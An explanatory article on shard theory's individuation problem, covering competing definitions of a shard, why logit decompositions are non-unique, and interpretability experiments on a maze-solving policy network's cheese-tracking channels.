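# The individuation problem for shards in neural networks

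## What is a shard, and what would it mean to tell one from another?

Shard theory is an account of how systems that learn from reward acquire their goals and habits. It covers artificial neural networks and, more speculatively, human beings. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), developed it in 2022. In their view, a trained agent rarely pursues one fixed objective. Instead, training leaves it with many influences on its decisions, each active in some situations and inactive in others. They call these influences shards.

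The individuation problem is how to say what makes something one shard, distinct from the rest. If a trained network divides into a definite set of shards, researchers can hope to find them, count them and follow them through training. If it doesn't, a phrase like "the juice-shard" reflects just one convenient way of dividing up a tangled computation, and someone else could divide it differently with equal justification.

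### How reward shapes a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what it computes. When the network's job is to choose actions, researchers call it a policy network. The function it computes is its policy: for each observation, a probability for every available action. Such a network typically gives each action a raw score first, the logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

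π(a | o) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the logit of action a when the agent observes o, and the sum is over all actions b. Raising one action's logit makes that action more likely and the others less likely.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in response to reward, a number that scores what happened. In the simplest version, an agent takes action a after observing o, reward R follows, and the weights θ change by

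Δθ = α R ∇_θ log π(a | o)

where α is a small step size. The gradient term is the direction of change that would make the action just taken more probable. Positive reward moves the weights in that direction and negative reward moves them the opposite way. The weights with the most influence on the action's probability change the most.

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions and computations were responsible for a reward, and learning algorithms do it crudely. If an agent does something useless just before doing something that earns reward, the update will probably strengthen the useless action too, as Leon Lang notes in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. In what follows, a reinforcement event is any occasion when reward changes the network so that the credited computations become more likely to recur.

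In the study of how neural networks work internally, a circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out an identifiable function, such as detecting an edge in an image. Ablation is a way of testing what a part does by removing it, or setting its output to zero, and looking at what changes.

### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner explained shards with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby's genes supply simple reward circuitry that responds to sugar on the tongue. Pope and Turner assume that the part of the brain that does most of the learning starts out more or less random. By luck, the baby gets some juice into its mouth. The sugar activates the reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand, including one that amounted to reaching out while a pouch was in view. That computation is then a little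 more likely to run the next time a pouch appears in a similar way, and it grows stronger if it brings juice again. The baby ends up with something like the rule "if the juice is in front of me, grab it."

That rule is useful only when juice is within reach, so anything that brings juice within reach tends to lead to reward as well. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, gives the example of a baby that already has a computation that reaches for bright red discs. The baby happens to cry, somebody brings a lollipop closer, the reaching computation takes over, and the baby gets sugar. Credit assignment then strengthens the crying along with the eating. The two computations have begun to form a chain that responds to a wider range of situations than either does alone.

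Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see and hear, and so it builds a model of the world that includes the concept of juice. The juice-related computations come to depend on that concept and begin to affect plans as well as movements. Pope and Turner describe this as "bidding". An active juice-shard operates in ways that have made juice-getting plans more probable in the past. If remembering drinking juice has tended to produce such plans, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of remembering it.

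They define a shard as the set of contextually activated computations that result from similar past reinforcement events. The juice-shard, for example, is all the influences on the baby's decisions that result from rewards for drinking juice. A subshard is a contextually activated component of a shard, such as the grabbing rule in the juice-shard.

Lang gives a simple picture of how shards might work in an artificial network, as a speculative claim that he neither endorses nor rejects. Each active shard contributes an amount to the score of each action, the last layer adds the contributions together, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose the juice-shard adds 2 to the logit for reaching towards the pouch, a shard for interacting with adults adds 1 to the logit for turning towards a parent, and nothing else is active. The baby then reaches for the pouch with probability e²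 / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. The picture is simple partly because it takes the two shards as given.

### Boundaries, number and persistence

The question of what makes something one shard is at least three questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

It can be hard to say which computations belong to the juice-shard at a given moment in training. The grabbing rule presumably does. The visual machinery that recognises a pouch is harder to place, since the baby may also use it to recognise toys. Udell allows that shards may share feature detectors (the circuits that register that something is present) or that each may have its own. If two shards share detectors, a boundary drawn around one will either include part of the other or leave the shared detectors in neither.

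It is also unclear how many shards to count. Discussions of the baby usually give it a juice-shard, a shard for interacting with adults and a shard for playing with toys. A coarser division would have a single shard for pleasant things within reach, and a finer one would separate juice in pouches from juice in cups. This question of granularity is partly independent of boundaries, much as one can count the peaks in a range of hills without knowing where each hill stops. One member of the project, in an early description, pictured shards rather like hills. On this view, a network has a continuous distribution over possible internal parts rather than a finite list of discrete modules, and shards are the regions where that distribution is dense. Shards can then have blurred edges, but their number depends on how dense a region has to be to qualify, and nobody has supplied a threshold.

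The problem of persistence is to say what makes a shard late in training the same one that existed earlier, given that training changes the weights at every step. An example from Lang shows the difficulty, although he uses it for another purpose. A person develops a desire to see apples, which at first leads them to get many apples. Later they come to value art, and the two desires together lead them to buy paintings of apples. The old computation is still there and has the same history, but its effect on the world has changed. Whether the apple-shard has survived or merged into something new depends on what one thinks made it the apple-shard in the first place.

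Some practical proposals depend on the answers. Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) sets out a plan in which developers instil "corrigibility shards", which lead a system to accept correction by humans, and then scale the system up. The conditions for success that he and Udell list include interpretability tools good enough to confirm that the intended shards are developing. To confirm that, a developer needs some way to recognise the same shard in a small network and in a much larger one.

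### Three criteria in one definition

Pope and Turner's definition has three parts, and each could be used to tell shards apart. Under the first, reinforcement history, computations belong to the same shard if similar events strengthened them. Under the second, activating context, they belong together if the same internal inputs activate them. The third is causal role. A shard is a computation that influences decisions, so one could group computations by their effects on later computations and actions.

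At the start of the juice story, history, context and causal role seem to pick out the same shard, because a single event supplies all three. Later in the story they no longer do. Crying for juice and grabbing it share a history of reinforcement by sugar, but they activate in different circumstances and do different things. They are one shard by history and two by context or causal role. The definition allows us to call them two subshards of a single shard, but that makes history the deciding criterion. Suppose juice and toys have both strengthened a single computation for reaching towards attractive objects. It has one kind of trigger and one kind of effect, but two histories. If history is again the deciding criterion, part of the juice-shard and part of the toy-shard are the same computation, and it is hard to see what the second label adds.

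History is also an imprecise criterion, because Pope and Turner's definition depends on which events are "similar" but includes no measure of similarity. Two sips from the same pouch are similar events, but it is unclear whether drinking juice and drinking milk are, or whether a sweet taste and a parent's smile are if both end in reward. The looser the standard of similarity, the fewer shards there will be.

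A useless action that happened to precede a reward is another awkward case. The update strengthened it, some context triggers it, and it affects behaviour, so it appears to meet Pope and Turner's conditions. Lang excludes it by defining a shard as a bundle of computations that were *useful* in steering towards the same or a similar type of reinforcement event, and he accepts that a trained agent therefore also contains reinforced computations that belong to no shard. Udell treats the difference as one of degree. He expects random jitters to pick up some reinforcement by accident, but not reliably enough to gather other computations around them, so they should stay small, something like tics. This leaves open how large a tic has to grow before it counts as a shard.

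### A gap that readers noticed early

Readers raised the problem soon after Pope and Turner published their original essay. One commenter, who thought the theory broadly right, assumed that a shard must be some group of neurons and asked how many neurons a shard has, whether that number changes over time, and whether neurons ever move from one shard to another during training. These questions are about the boundaries and persistence of shards, and the commenter suspected that they couldn't be answered until somebody described shards mathematically.

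In *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge (2022) recalled two puzzles from his first reading. The first was why an agent would repeat behaviour that reward had strengthened in the past instead of aiming at reward itself. He resolved it by thinking of a trained policy as a store of cached responses rather than a procedure that works out the best action afresh each time. The second was why behaviour should split into shards at all, even if the policy is a cache. A store of responses might be one smooth function with no natural divisions, so this question comes before any question about how many shards there are.

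Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022, stated the complaint most plainly. As far as he could tell, there was no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He was unsure how he would find one in a neural network, or even in himself. He also observed that almost any policy can be divided into fragments, which suggests that merely producing a list of parts achieves little. He advised finding a working definition or a formalism, even a toy one, and looking for shards in small trained agents.

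The definitions in use at the time support his view, since they differ in ways that affect how many shards a network contains. Kwa's definition has the fewest conditions. He defines a shard as "a contextually-activated circuit responsible for some behaviors", and his glossary treats reward in a separate entry, as something that strengthens or weakens shards rather than part of what makes them shards. Suppose an engineer set a network's weights by hand and happened to reproduce a trained network exactly. The two networks would behave identically in every situation and, by Kwa's definition, would contain the same shards, but by Pope and Turner's definition, read strictly, the handmade one would contain none.

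The community wiki entry, also titled *Shard Theory* and last edited in January 2026, describes a shard as a computation that circuits *implement*, whereas Kwa identifies the shard with the circuit itself. If a network carries out the same computation in two places, Kwa's wording suggests two shards, but the wiki's would allow one.

| Source | What kind of thing a shard is | Is reinforcement history part of the definition? | What groups computations into one shard |
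|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and Turner | A set of computations | Yes | Similar past reinforcement events |
| Udell | A behaviour-steering subcircuit, usually a chain of simpler ones | Implied by his account of how shards form | Links that reinforcement has forged |
| Kwa | A circuit | No | Responsibility for "some behaviors" |
| Lang | A set of computations | Yes, along with past usefulness | Steering towards the same or a similar type of event |
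| Wiki entry | A computation that circuits implement | No, though reinforcement strengthens it | No stated rule |

Lang doubts that the definition was ever meant to do so much. "Definitions do not constitute theorems", he writes, and in his view calling some of an agent's computations "shards" does not yet predict anything about that agent. The concept may still be useful if it leads people to reason about the mechanisms that training builds. This is a fair defence of the word, but it does not help anyone who wants to say that a particular network has four shards, or that one of them has grown stronger.

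Pope and Turner do not seem to have given a sharper definition since. In October 2024, Turner described shards as influential circuits that specialise according to the abstractions a network has learned and that together produce the network's behaviour. This version leaves out reinforcement history. Turner still thought a formal theory was possible and hoped to supervise work on one, but he wished he had called the idea a "frame" instead of a theory. He also conceded that it is less obvious what the shards should be in a chatbot built on a language model than in a person or a maze-solving network. In a 2026 discussion thread on the question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, the opening post was based on Chan's nine theses, and a reply cited Lang's list as a further breakdown.

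## Can the same behaviour be divided into shards in many ways?

Chan's remark that almost any policy can be divided into fragments has an exact counterpart in Lang's simple picture, where each active shard adds an amount to the logit of each action. Suppose two influences, f₁ and f₂, together produce an agent's behaviour. The logit of action a when the agent observes o is

z(o, a) = f₁(o, a) + f₂(o, a)

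Now take any other function g of observations and actions, add it to f₁ and subtract it from f₂:

(f₁ + g) + (f₂ − g) = f₁ + f₂

The logits haven't changed, so softmax gives the same probabilities and the agent acts the same way in every situation, but the two influences are different from before. Watching the agent for longer can't distinguish the two versions, because both fit every possible observation equally well.

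The amounts moved between shards can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go to a piece of cheese or to a corner. It may be indifferent, or it may have one drive that adds 100 to the logit for cheese and another that subtracts 100 from it. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a more general result. They treat each part of an agent, which they call a subagent, as a probability distribution over outcomes. They combine subagents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each distribution to a power that acts as its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product to sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so this is the same operation as adding logits. They show that any policy that gives every outcome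 some probability can be factored into any number of subagents from two upwards, all different from each other and from the whole. An analyst can even choose some of the subagents arbitrarily and still find others that combine with them to give the same policy. An analyst who believes that an agent has a drive towards corners can therefore always produce a list of subagents that includes that drive.

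### Three accounts of one choice

An invented example shows what is at stake, though researchers have also studied a real maze-solving network with a similar conflict. An agent chooses between a piece of cheese and a corner. The corner is always the same distance away, while the cheese may be near, at a middling distance or far. With only two actions, softmax depends only on the logit for cheese minus the logit for the corner. Call this difference d, the logit advantage of the cheese. The probability of choosing the cheese is then

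1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the advantage is +2 when the cheese is near, 0 when it is at a medium distance and −2 when it is far. The agent then goes to the cheese with probability 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively. Three analysts could agree on all of these numbers and still divide the agent into different shards.

| Division | Part | Near | Middling | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheese shard, stronger when the cheese is closer | +4 | +2 | 0 |
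| A | Corner shard, always active | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | "Go to the nearer target" shard | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | Near-cheese shard, which favours the cheese | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Far-cheese shard, which favours the corner | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The parts of each division add up to +2, 0 and −2. Moving 2 from the cheese shard to the corner shard at every distance turns A into B and cancels the corner shard completely. Making the same transfer only at the near and middling distances turns A into C.

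These divisions suggest different agents. Under A, the agent likes cheese and is always drawn to corners. Under B, it has no interest in either and only wants a short path. Under C, it has two separate habits, one for near cheese and one for far cheese.

B could describe a textbook rational agent whose choices are slightly noisy. Suppose both targets are worth the same, each step reduces utility by one unit, the corner is four steps away and the cheese is two, four or six steps away. The cheese's advantage in utility is then +2, 0 or −2, which matches the logits in the example. An agent with a single goal therefore behaves exactly like C's pair of habits.

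In the discussion of his nine theses, Chan noted that even an agent that maximises one utility function has a policy that can be divided into fragments, so the availability of fragments is no evidence for shard theory over other models of learned agents. He thought the more substantial claim was that different shards care about different things, such as juice or candy, and that this did not match his inner experience. Turner has maintained, in another discussion, that the theory does exclude some lists of influences, because a shard should be active only in contexts like those in which credit assignment strengthened it. That argument depends on facts about training and activation, which the policy alone doesn't contain.

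### Removing a part

The three divisions give the same behaviour only while the agent is intact. Suppose an experimenter removes whatever pulls the agent towards the corner. Under A, that is the corner shard, and under C, it is the far-cheese shard. B has no separate pull towards the corner, so the experimenter would have to remove the whole shard.

| | Near | Middling | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
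| A without the corner shard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| B without its only shard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C without the far-cheese shard | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tests with only far cheese would give 0.50 in every case, so they couldn't show which division was right. With near or middling cheese, the results differ. A, B and C describe the behaviour equally well, but they could be competing hypotheses about what happens inside the network.

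This works only if the parts correspond to something removable. If the network compares the two distances in a single step, it may contain nothing that matches A's constant attraction to corners. Adjusting the output doesn't solve this problem, because adding 2 to the logit for cheese will produce A's figures of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50 in any network with this policy, however it works inside. For a fair test, the experimenter has to remove something in the network itself, such as a group of neurons or a set of weights, and see whether the effect is the one that A, B or C implies.

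Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a real example of how much about a network its behaviour can leave undetermined. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The picture shows the network's complete behaviour, because it includes the output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers. They then gave a copy of the architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

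Kumar and colleagues then varied individual weights. In the Picbreeder network, some weights controlled recognisable features. One changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained copy, varying a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry in an incoherent way. The disorder persisted when they varied the weights along random directions instead of one at a time, so they consider it unlikely that the copy has equally tidy parts spread across many weights.

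The experiment shows that interventions can reveal facts about a network's organisation that can't be learned from its behaviour alone. It also suggests that the answer may differ between networks, since an analyst could reasonably speak of a mouth part in the Picbreeder network but would struggle to find one in the copy. It doesn't show that either network has a unique set of parts, because it compares two networks rather than two divisions of one network.

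*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation using the idea of a gauge, borrowed from physics. Here a gauge is the range of ways to redescribe a system's internal representation while keeping certain outputs fixed. The range is large if only the observed outputs have to stay the same. It is smaller if the effects of interventions have to stay the same too, but more than one description may still be left.

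### Can a rule pick out the right division?

Ruling out the stranger divisions from the start might avoid much of this problem, but many rival divisions would remain. For example, shards are supposed to be active only in some contexts, which counts against A's corner shard because it is always active. That requirement still allows a division in which one part contributes +5, 0 and 0 at the three distances and another contributes −3, 0 and −2. Both parts are inactive when the cheese is at the middle distance, and together they give the same policy.

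A stricter rule would forbid two shards from being active at once. The active shard would then have to account for everything the agent did in that context, leaving nothing to transfer between shards. But this would also rule out conflict between shards. A baby drawn to both the juice and an interesting adult would need a single shard for that exact situation, and the theory would lose much of its appeal.

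Lee and colleagues study another kind of condition, that every subagent must benefit from being part of the whole. A subagent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the subagent gives it. A subagent benefits if its average score is higher when the whole agent determines the outcome than when the subagent does so alone. They prove that the subagents cannot all strictly benefit when there are only two outcomes, so this condition would rule out every division of the cheese agent. With three or more outcomes, some policies have divisions in which every subagent strictly benefits, but these divisions are not unique. Because a subagent's benefit varies continuously with its probabilities, as Lee and colleagues show, one can transfer a small enough amount from one subagent to another and they will all still benefit. Whether a part benefits can also depend on how finely the agent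 is divided, since a subagent that gains from joining the whole may contain a smaller subagent that loses.

Statisticians face a version of the same problem and have a neater solution. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) examines models that predict an outcome by adding up an effect for each variable and extra effects for combinations of variables. Suppose a baby reaches out whenever it sees juice, a toy or both. One model has a single effect of +1 for "juice or toy". Another has +1 for juice, +1 for a toy and −1 for the two together. The models make identical predictions, but only the second seems to show juice and toys interfering with each other.

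Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring each effect to average zero across the values of any variable it involves, weighted by how common those values are. The effects assigned to combinations of variables then cover only what the separate variables cannot account for, and under fairly mild conditions exactly one division meets this requirement. When they applied the procedure to models trained on several real datasets, the effects often changed a lot, and sometimes the new effects contradicted the original ones.

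In the cheese example, this rule would separate a constant bias from an effect of distance that averages zero. If the three distances are equally common, the bias is zero and the result is B. But suppose the cheese is near 60% of the time, at a middling distance 30% of the time and far 10% of the time. Its average advantage is then

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1

The agent now has a constant bias of +1 towards cheese, and the effects of distance are +1, −1 and −3. The network is the same as before, and only the mixture of situations has changed. One could always use the mixture from training, which is at least a fact about the network's history. It is harder to justify the requirement that effects average zero by appeal to that history. The requirement is a sensible convention for reporting results, but we have no particular reason to expect a network to compute its decisions in parts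 that obey it.

Preferring the simplest division doesn't solve the problem either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider splitting a person's policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. Someone who eats cake may like cake and plan well, or hate cake and consistently choose what they want least.

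Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't exclude the perfectly bad planner. They measure something's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the cake-hater is about as simple as the cake-lover, because their descriptions differ only by a couple of minus signs. Some of the simplest answers are degenerate, such as a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the person wants.

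Much the same argument applies to shards. Anyone with a list of shards can add them up to recover the policy, so no list can be much simpler than the policy. A list whose only entry is the entire policy is therefore about as simple as a list can be, and an observer who relied on simplicity alone could report a single shard for every agent. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer of a human needs assumptions that behaviour cannot supply. An observer of a neural network is in a better position because they can also inspect and change its internals.

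### Sorting subshards into shards

Suppose experimenters overcame all of these difficulties and found ten subshards in a network, each with a known location and effect. They would still have to decide which subshards belonged to the same shard. If each subshard belongs to only one shard, three subshards can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any two together and the third alone. Ten can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion, according to *Bell or exponential numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). There are even more ways if a subshard can belong to several shards.

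The large number of possible divisions does not by itself make the choice between them arbitrary. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten animals into groups, but a zoologist grouping them by species would reject nearly all of these. Whether the choice of shards is arbitrary depends on whether a network contains anything comparable to species.

Ablation is less obviously useful here than in the cheese example. Removing the juice-grabbing and crying subshards together would have the same effect under all 115,975 groupings, because each subshard does the same thing under all of them. The groupings differ only in which subshards they count as one shard. Favouring a particular grouping would require some further fact that connects the subshards it puts together, such as a shared history, context or causal role.

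### Arbitrary, plural or vague

Failing to find a unique division with sharp boundaries is compatible with three different situations, only one of which makes shards purely a matter of interpretation.

Dividing up a country can illustrate three different problems. *Arbitrariness* means that no division is privileged. A surveyor could lay a square grid over the country, and nothing about the country would favour this grid over one shifted a mile to the east. *Plurality* means that several divisions are privileged. A geographer could divide the country by river basin and a linguist by language, and both maps would follow real features of the country even though they cut across each other. *Vagueness* means that one division is privileged but its edges are blurred. The country might have two mountain ranges, with no exact point at which the foothills become the plain.

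The difference matters for a claim such as "the juice-shard has grown stronger". If the division is arbitrary, the claim mostly reflects the analyst's choice of division, because another analyst could assign some of the juice-shard's influence to other shards and report that it had shrunk. If there are several privileged divisions, the claim may be true of a shard defined by its history and false of one defined by its causal role, so the speaker has to say which they mean. If only the edges are vague, the claim is fine unless all of the growth is in the borderline parts, such as the visual machinery that recognises both juice and toys.

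Moving g from one influence to another shows only that behaviour alone doesn't determine the division into shards. To show that the division is arbitrary, one would also have to show that nothing else about the network or its training determines it. Some philosophers have argued for a broader claim of this kind about computation in general, but it doesn't follow from the algebra of logits.

A division is privileged if facts about the network or its training favour it over its rivals, whatever the observer's purpose. At a minimum, its parts should be things an experimenter can find and change. It should also correctly predict the results of some interventions that its rivals get wrong, or get right only by copying its parts. For instance, if A's predictions were correct, a supporter of B could match them by splitting the "nearer target" shard into a cheese part and a corner part, but this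 would amount to accepting A.

An algorithm that returns a single division into shards doesn't show that only one division is possible, because the uniqueness may come from the algorithm. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, a proposal for extracting shards automatically, openly adopts "somewhat-arbitrary definitions" so that it has something to turn into code. That is a reasonable way to begin, but if modest changes to those definitions produced a completely different list of shards, it would be hard to maintain that the shards belonged to the network.

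Further training could provide evidence too. Suppose the cheese agent received more reward for going to near cheese, until the logit advantage of doing so rose from +2 to +4. If A is right and the cheese shard grows as a unit, its contributions might rise by half, from +4, +2 and 0 to +6, +3 and 0. The agent would then go to cheese at the middling distance with probability 0.73, despite having no extra training there. If C is right and only the near-cheese shard grows, that probability would stay at 0.50.

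## How many shards does the maze-solving network have?

The cheese agent in the last section was invented, but it has a real counterpart. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes, where the mouse often has to choose between a piece of cheese and a corner. Turner supervised the project, which is the main attempt to find shard-like influences inside an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

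### A mouse trained on cheese in one corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for an earlier study. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse up, down, left or right or keeps it still. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

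During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region, and the network learned to reach it reliably. When experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. In some mazes it ends up at neither.

Turner had expected behaviour of this kind. In an earlier discussion, he imagined an agent trained on mazes whose exit was always in the right half. He predicted that it might have a "going right" component, which would raise the logits of rightward moves, and, if the exit was red, another component for going to red things. The agent could then go to red squares when any were visible and otherwise go right.

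Shortly before publishing the first results on the mouse, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) to divide their confidence among three possibilities. The network might plan around a single objective, have several goals that different contexts activate, or contain something weirder. One reader leaned towards several goals but thought something weirder quite likely. Another gave the single objective 0.5% and something weirder 99%, and wrote that the figure for several goals depended on the definition, which was to be the main difficulty in interpreting the results.

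### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside its training region and the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. They call the square where the two paths separate the decision square.

They then used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three features were enough for 82.4% accuracy:

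- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances increased. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, and the regression on the three features makes over a third fewer errors. The mouse's choices clearly depend on context, although the regression can't distinguish a mouse that went to the corner from one that got stuck somewhere else.

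These results count against a simple account in which the agent values the cheese and the corner at fixed amounts and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it. With the cheese at a given distance from the decision square, the mouse chooses it less often when it is farther from the corner. Under the simple account, the mouse should usually choose it more often, because the corner is usually farther from the decision square too and should therefore be less attractive. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first write-up, posted in March 2023, shows the mouse making a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but not going two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner in another.

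Mini and colleagues also emphasise that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters even after controlling for the number of steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two distances are closely correlated and leaving out straight-line distance reduces the regression's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When the team repeated the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region, the effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

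### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly follows the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether these channels influence decisions by carrying the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels do work this way, the replacement should make little difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the agent behave as though the cheese had moved. They also replaced eleven randomly chosen channels for comparison.

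| Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes where the likeliest action at the decision square changed (200 mazes, cheese-tracking channels) | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes, cheese-tracking channels) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities (30 mazes, random channels) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese-tracking channels affect decisions by carrying the cheese's location. They probably also carry other information, since replacing them changed the most likely action in 11% of mazes even when the cheese was in the same place. The average changes in probability look small, but they are averaged over every open square in a maze and could hide large changes at a few important squares.

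The team also changed a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations at that layer. Setting it to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked best for places near the path to the top-right corner.

To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path to a target. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. This is only partial control, since a mouse with a 0.647 chance of making each move correctly would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1% of the time. With a 0.695 chance, it would do so a little under 3% of the time.

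Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that they missed some of the network's cheese-seeking circuits. That seems likely, but some of the shortfall could also come from the crudeness of the edits, which changed only one activation per channel, whereas real cheese changes a whole pattern of activations in each channel.

### No matching circuit for the corner

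Mini and colleagues didn't identify any channels for the corner goal. The closest thing they found was a "top-right vector". To compute it, they altered a maze so that the mouse could get farther into the top-right corner, recorded the network's activations, and subtracted the activations for the original maze. Adding the vector to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner.

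Subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, as it should have if the vector measured the strength of a drive to go there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that adding the vector raises that priority. The vector may instead make the network respond as if there were an open path to the extreme corner, since that is how the two mazes differ.

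The researchers made a "cheese vector" in a similar way, by comparing the network's activations on the same maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often acted as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects at once. The two influences can therefore be changed somewhat independently, but only the cheese goal has a circuit that has been even partly located.

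### One, two, eleven or more

An analyst could argue that the network has a single shard, which chooses a destination and goes there. On this view, the eleven channels only encode where the cheese is, and changing them redirects the mouse by giving it a false location. One reader of the team's March 2023 post raised a similar objection, asking why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode a belief about the cheese's location. A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place that tracks the cheese. By that definition, changing the encoded location changes the motivation.

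Counting one shard assumes that information about a destination is an input to the shard, not part of it. It also assumes that the same machinery takes the mouse to every destination, which nobody has shown. If such machinery exists, it doesn't handle all destinations equally well, because the edits work much better in some parts of the maze than in others.

Someone who has watched the mouse and classifies shards by where they lead would naturally count two, one for cheese and one for the corner. The two vectors lend this some support. However, the team initially expected these two goals and later described that as a mistake. They had been treating mazes where the mouse went to neither place as exceptions, and they came to think that its goals were "richer" than a combination of the two. The cheese and corner influences are also hard to describe separately, because the best predictor of whether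 the mouse reaches the cheese is how far the cheese is from the corner. Without that feature, the regression's accuracy falls to 75.9%. The team says that being near the corner activates the cheese shard more strongly, but one could also say that the network has a single tendency to seek cheese in the top right, which extends imperfectly to other places.

Counting eleven shards means treating each cheese-tracking channel as the start of a separate computation. Grietzer favours a version of this view, in which each channel is a gate to a slightly different computation that pursues cheese under slightly different conditions. In the terms used here, these computations would be subshards of a cheese shard. The team's evidence is that editing channel 42 had a very different effect from editing channel 55 and seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze.

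But editing channel 88 had almost the same effect as editing channel 55, so those two may belong to one subshard. In some experiments, the team used only seven of the channels, which they labelled "effective", and this suggests that the other four matter less. The number of channels also depends partly on the network's designers, who gave this layer 128. A network with twice as many might spread the same information over more channels and behave the same way.

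The count could also be higher than eleven. The team probably missed some cheese circuits, and any circuits for the corner would add to the total. Another division appears later in the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up from July 2023, describes channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions of movement. High activity means "go up" in channel 121 and "go right" in channel 73.

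When channel 121 was highly active in mazes like those used in training, the path to the cheese almost always led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was outside its training region, high activity in the channel still sent the mouse up in 95% of mazes, but the cheese was in that direction in only 39%. In the rest, going up led towards the corner. Setting the channel to zero in mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner increased the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

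Channel 121 helps the mouse reach both the cheese and the corner, so it belongs to two shards if we count them by destination. If we count by direction instead, "up" and "right" look like the shards, and cheese and corner are two circumstances that activate them. In training, channel 73 was active when the path to the cheese led right. This makes it more like a signal to turn right than a preference for the right-hand side of the maze, so it may not be the "going right" component that Turner predicted.

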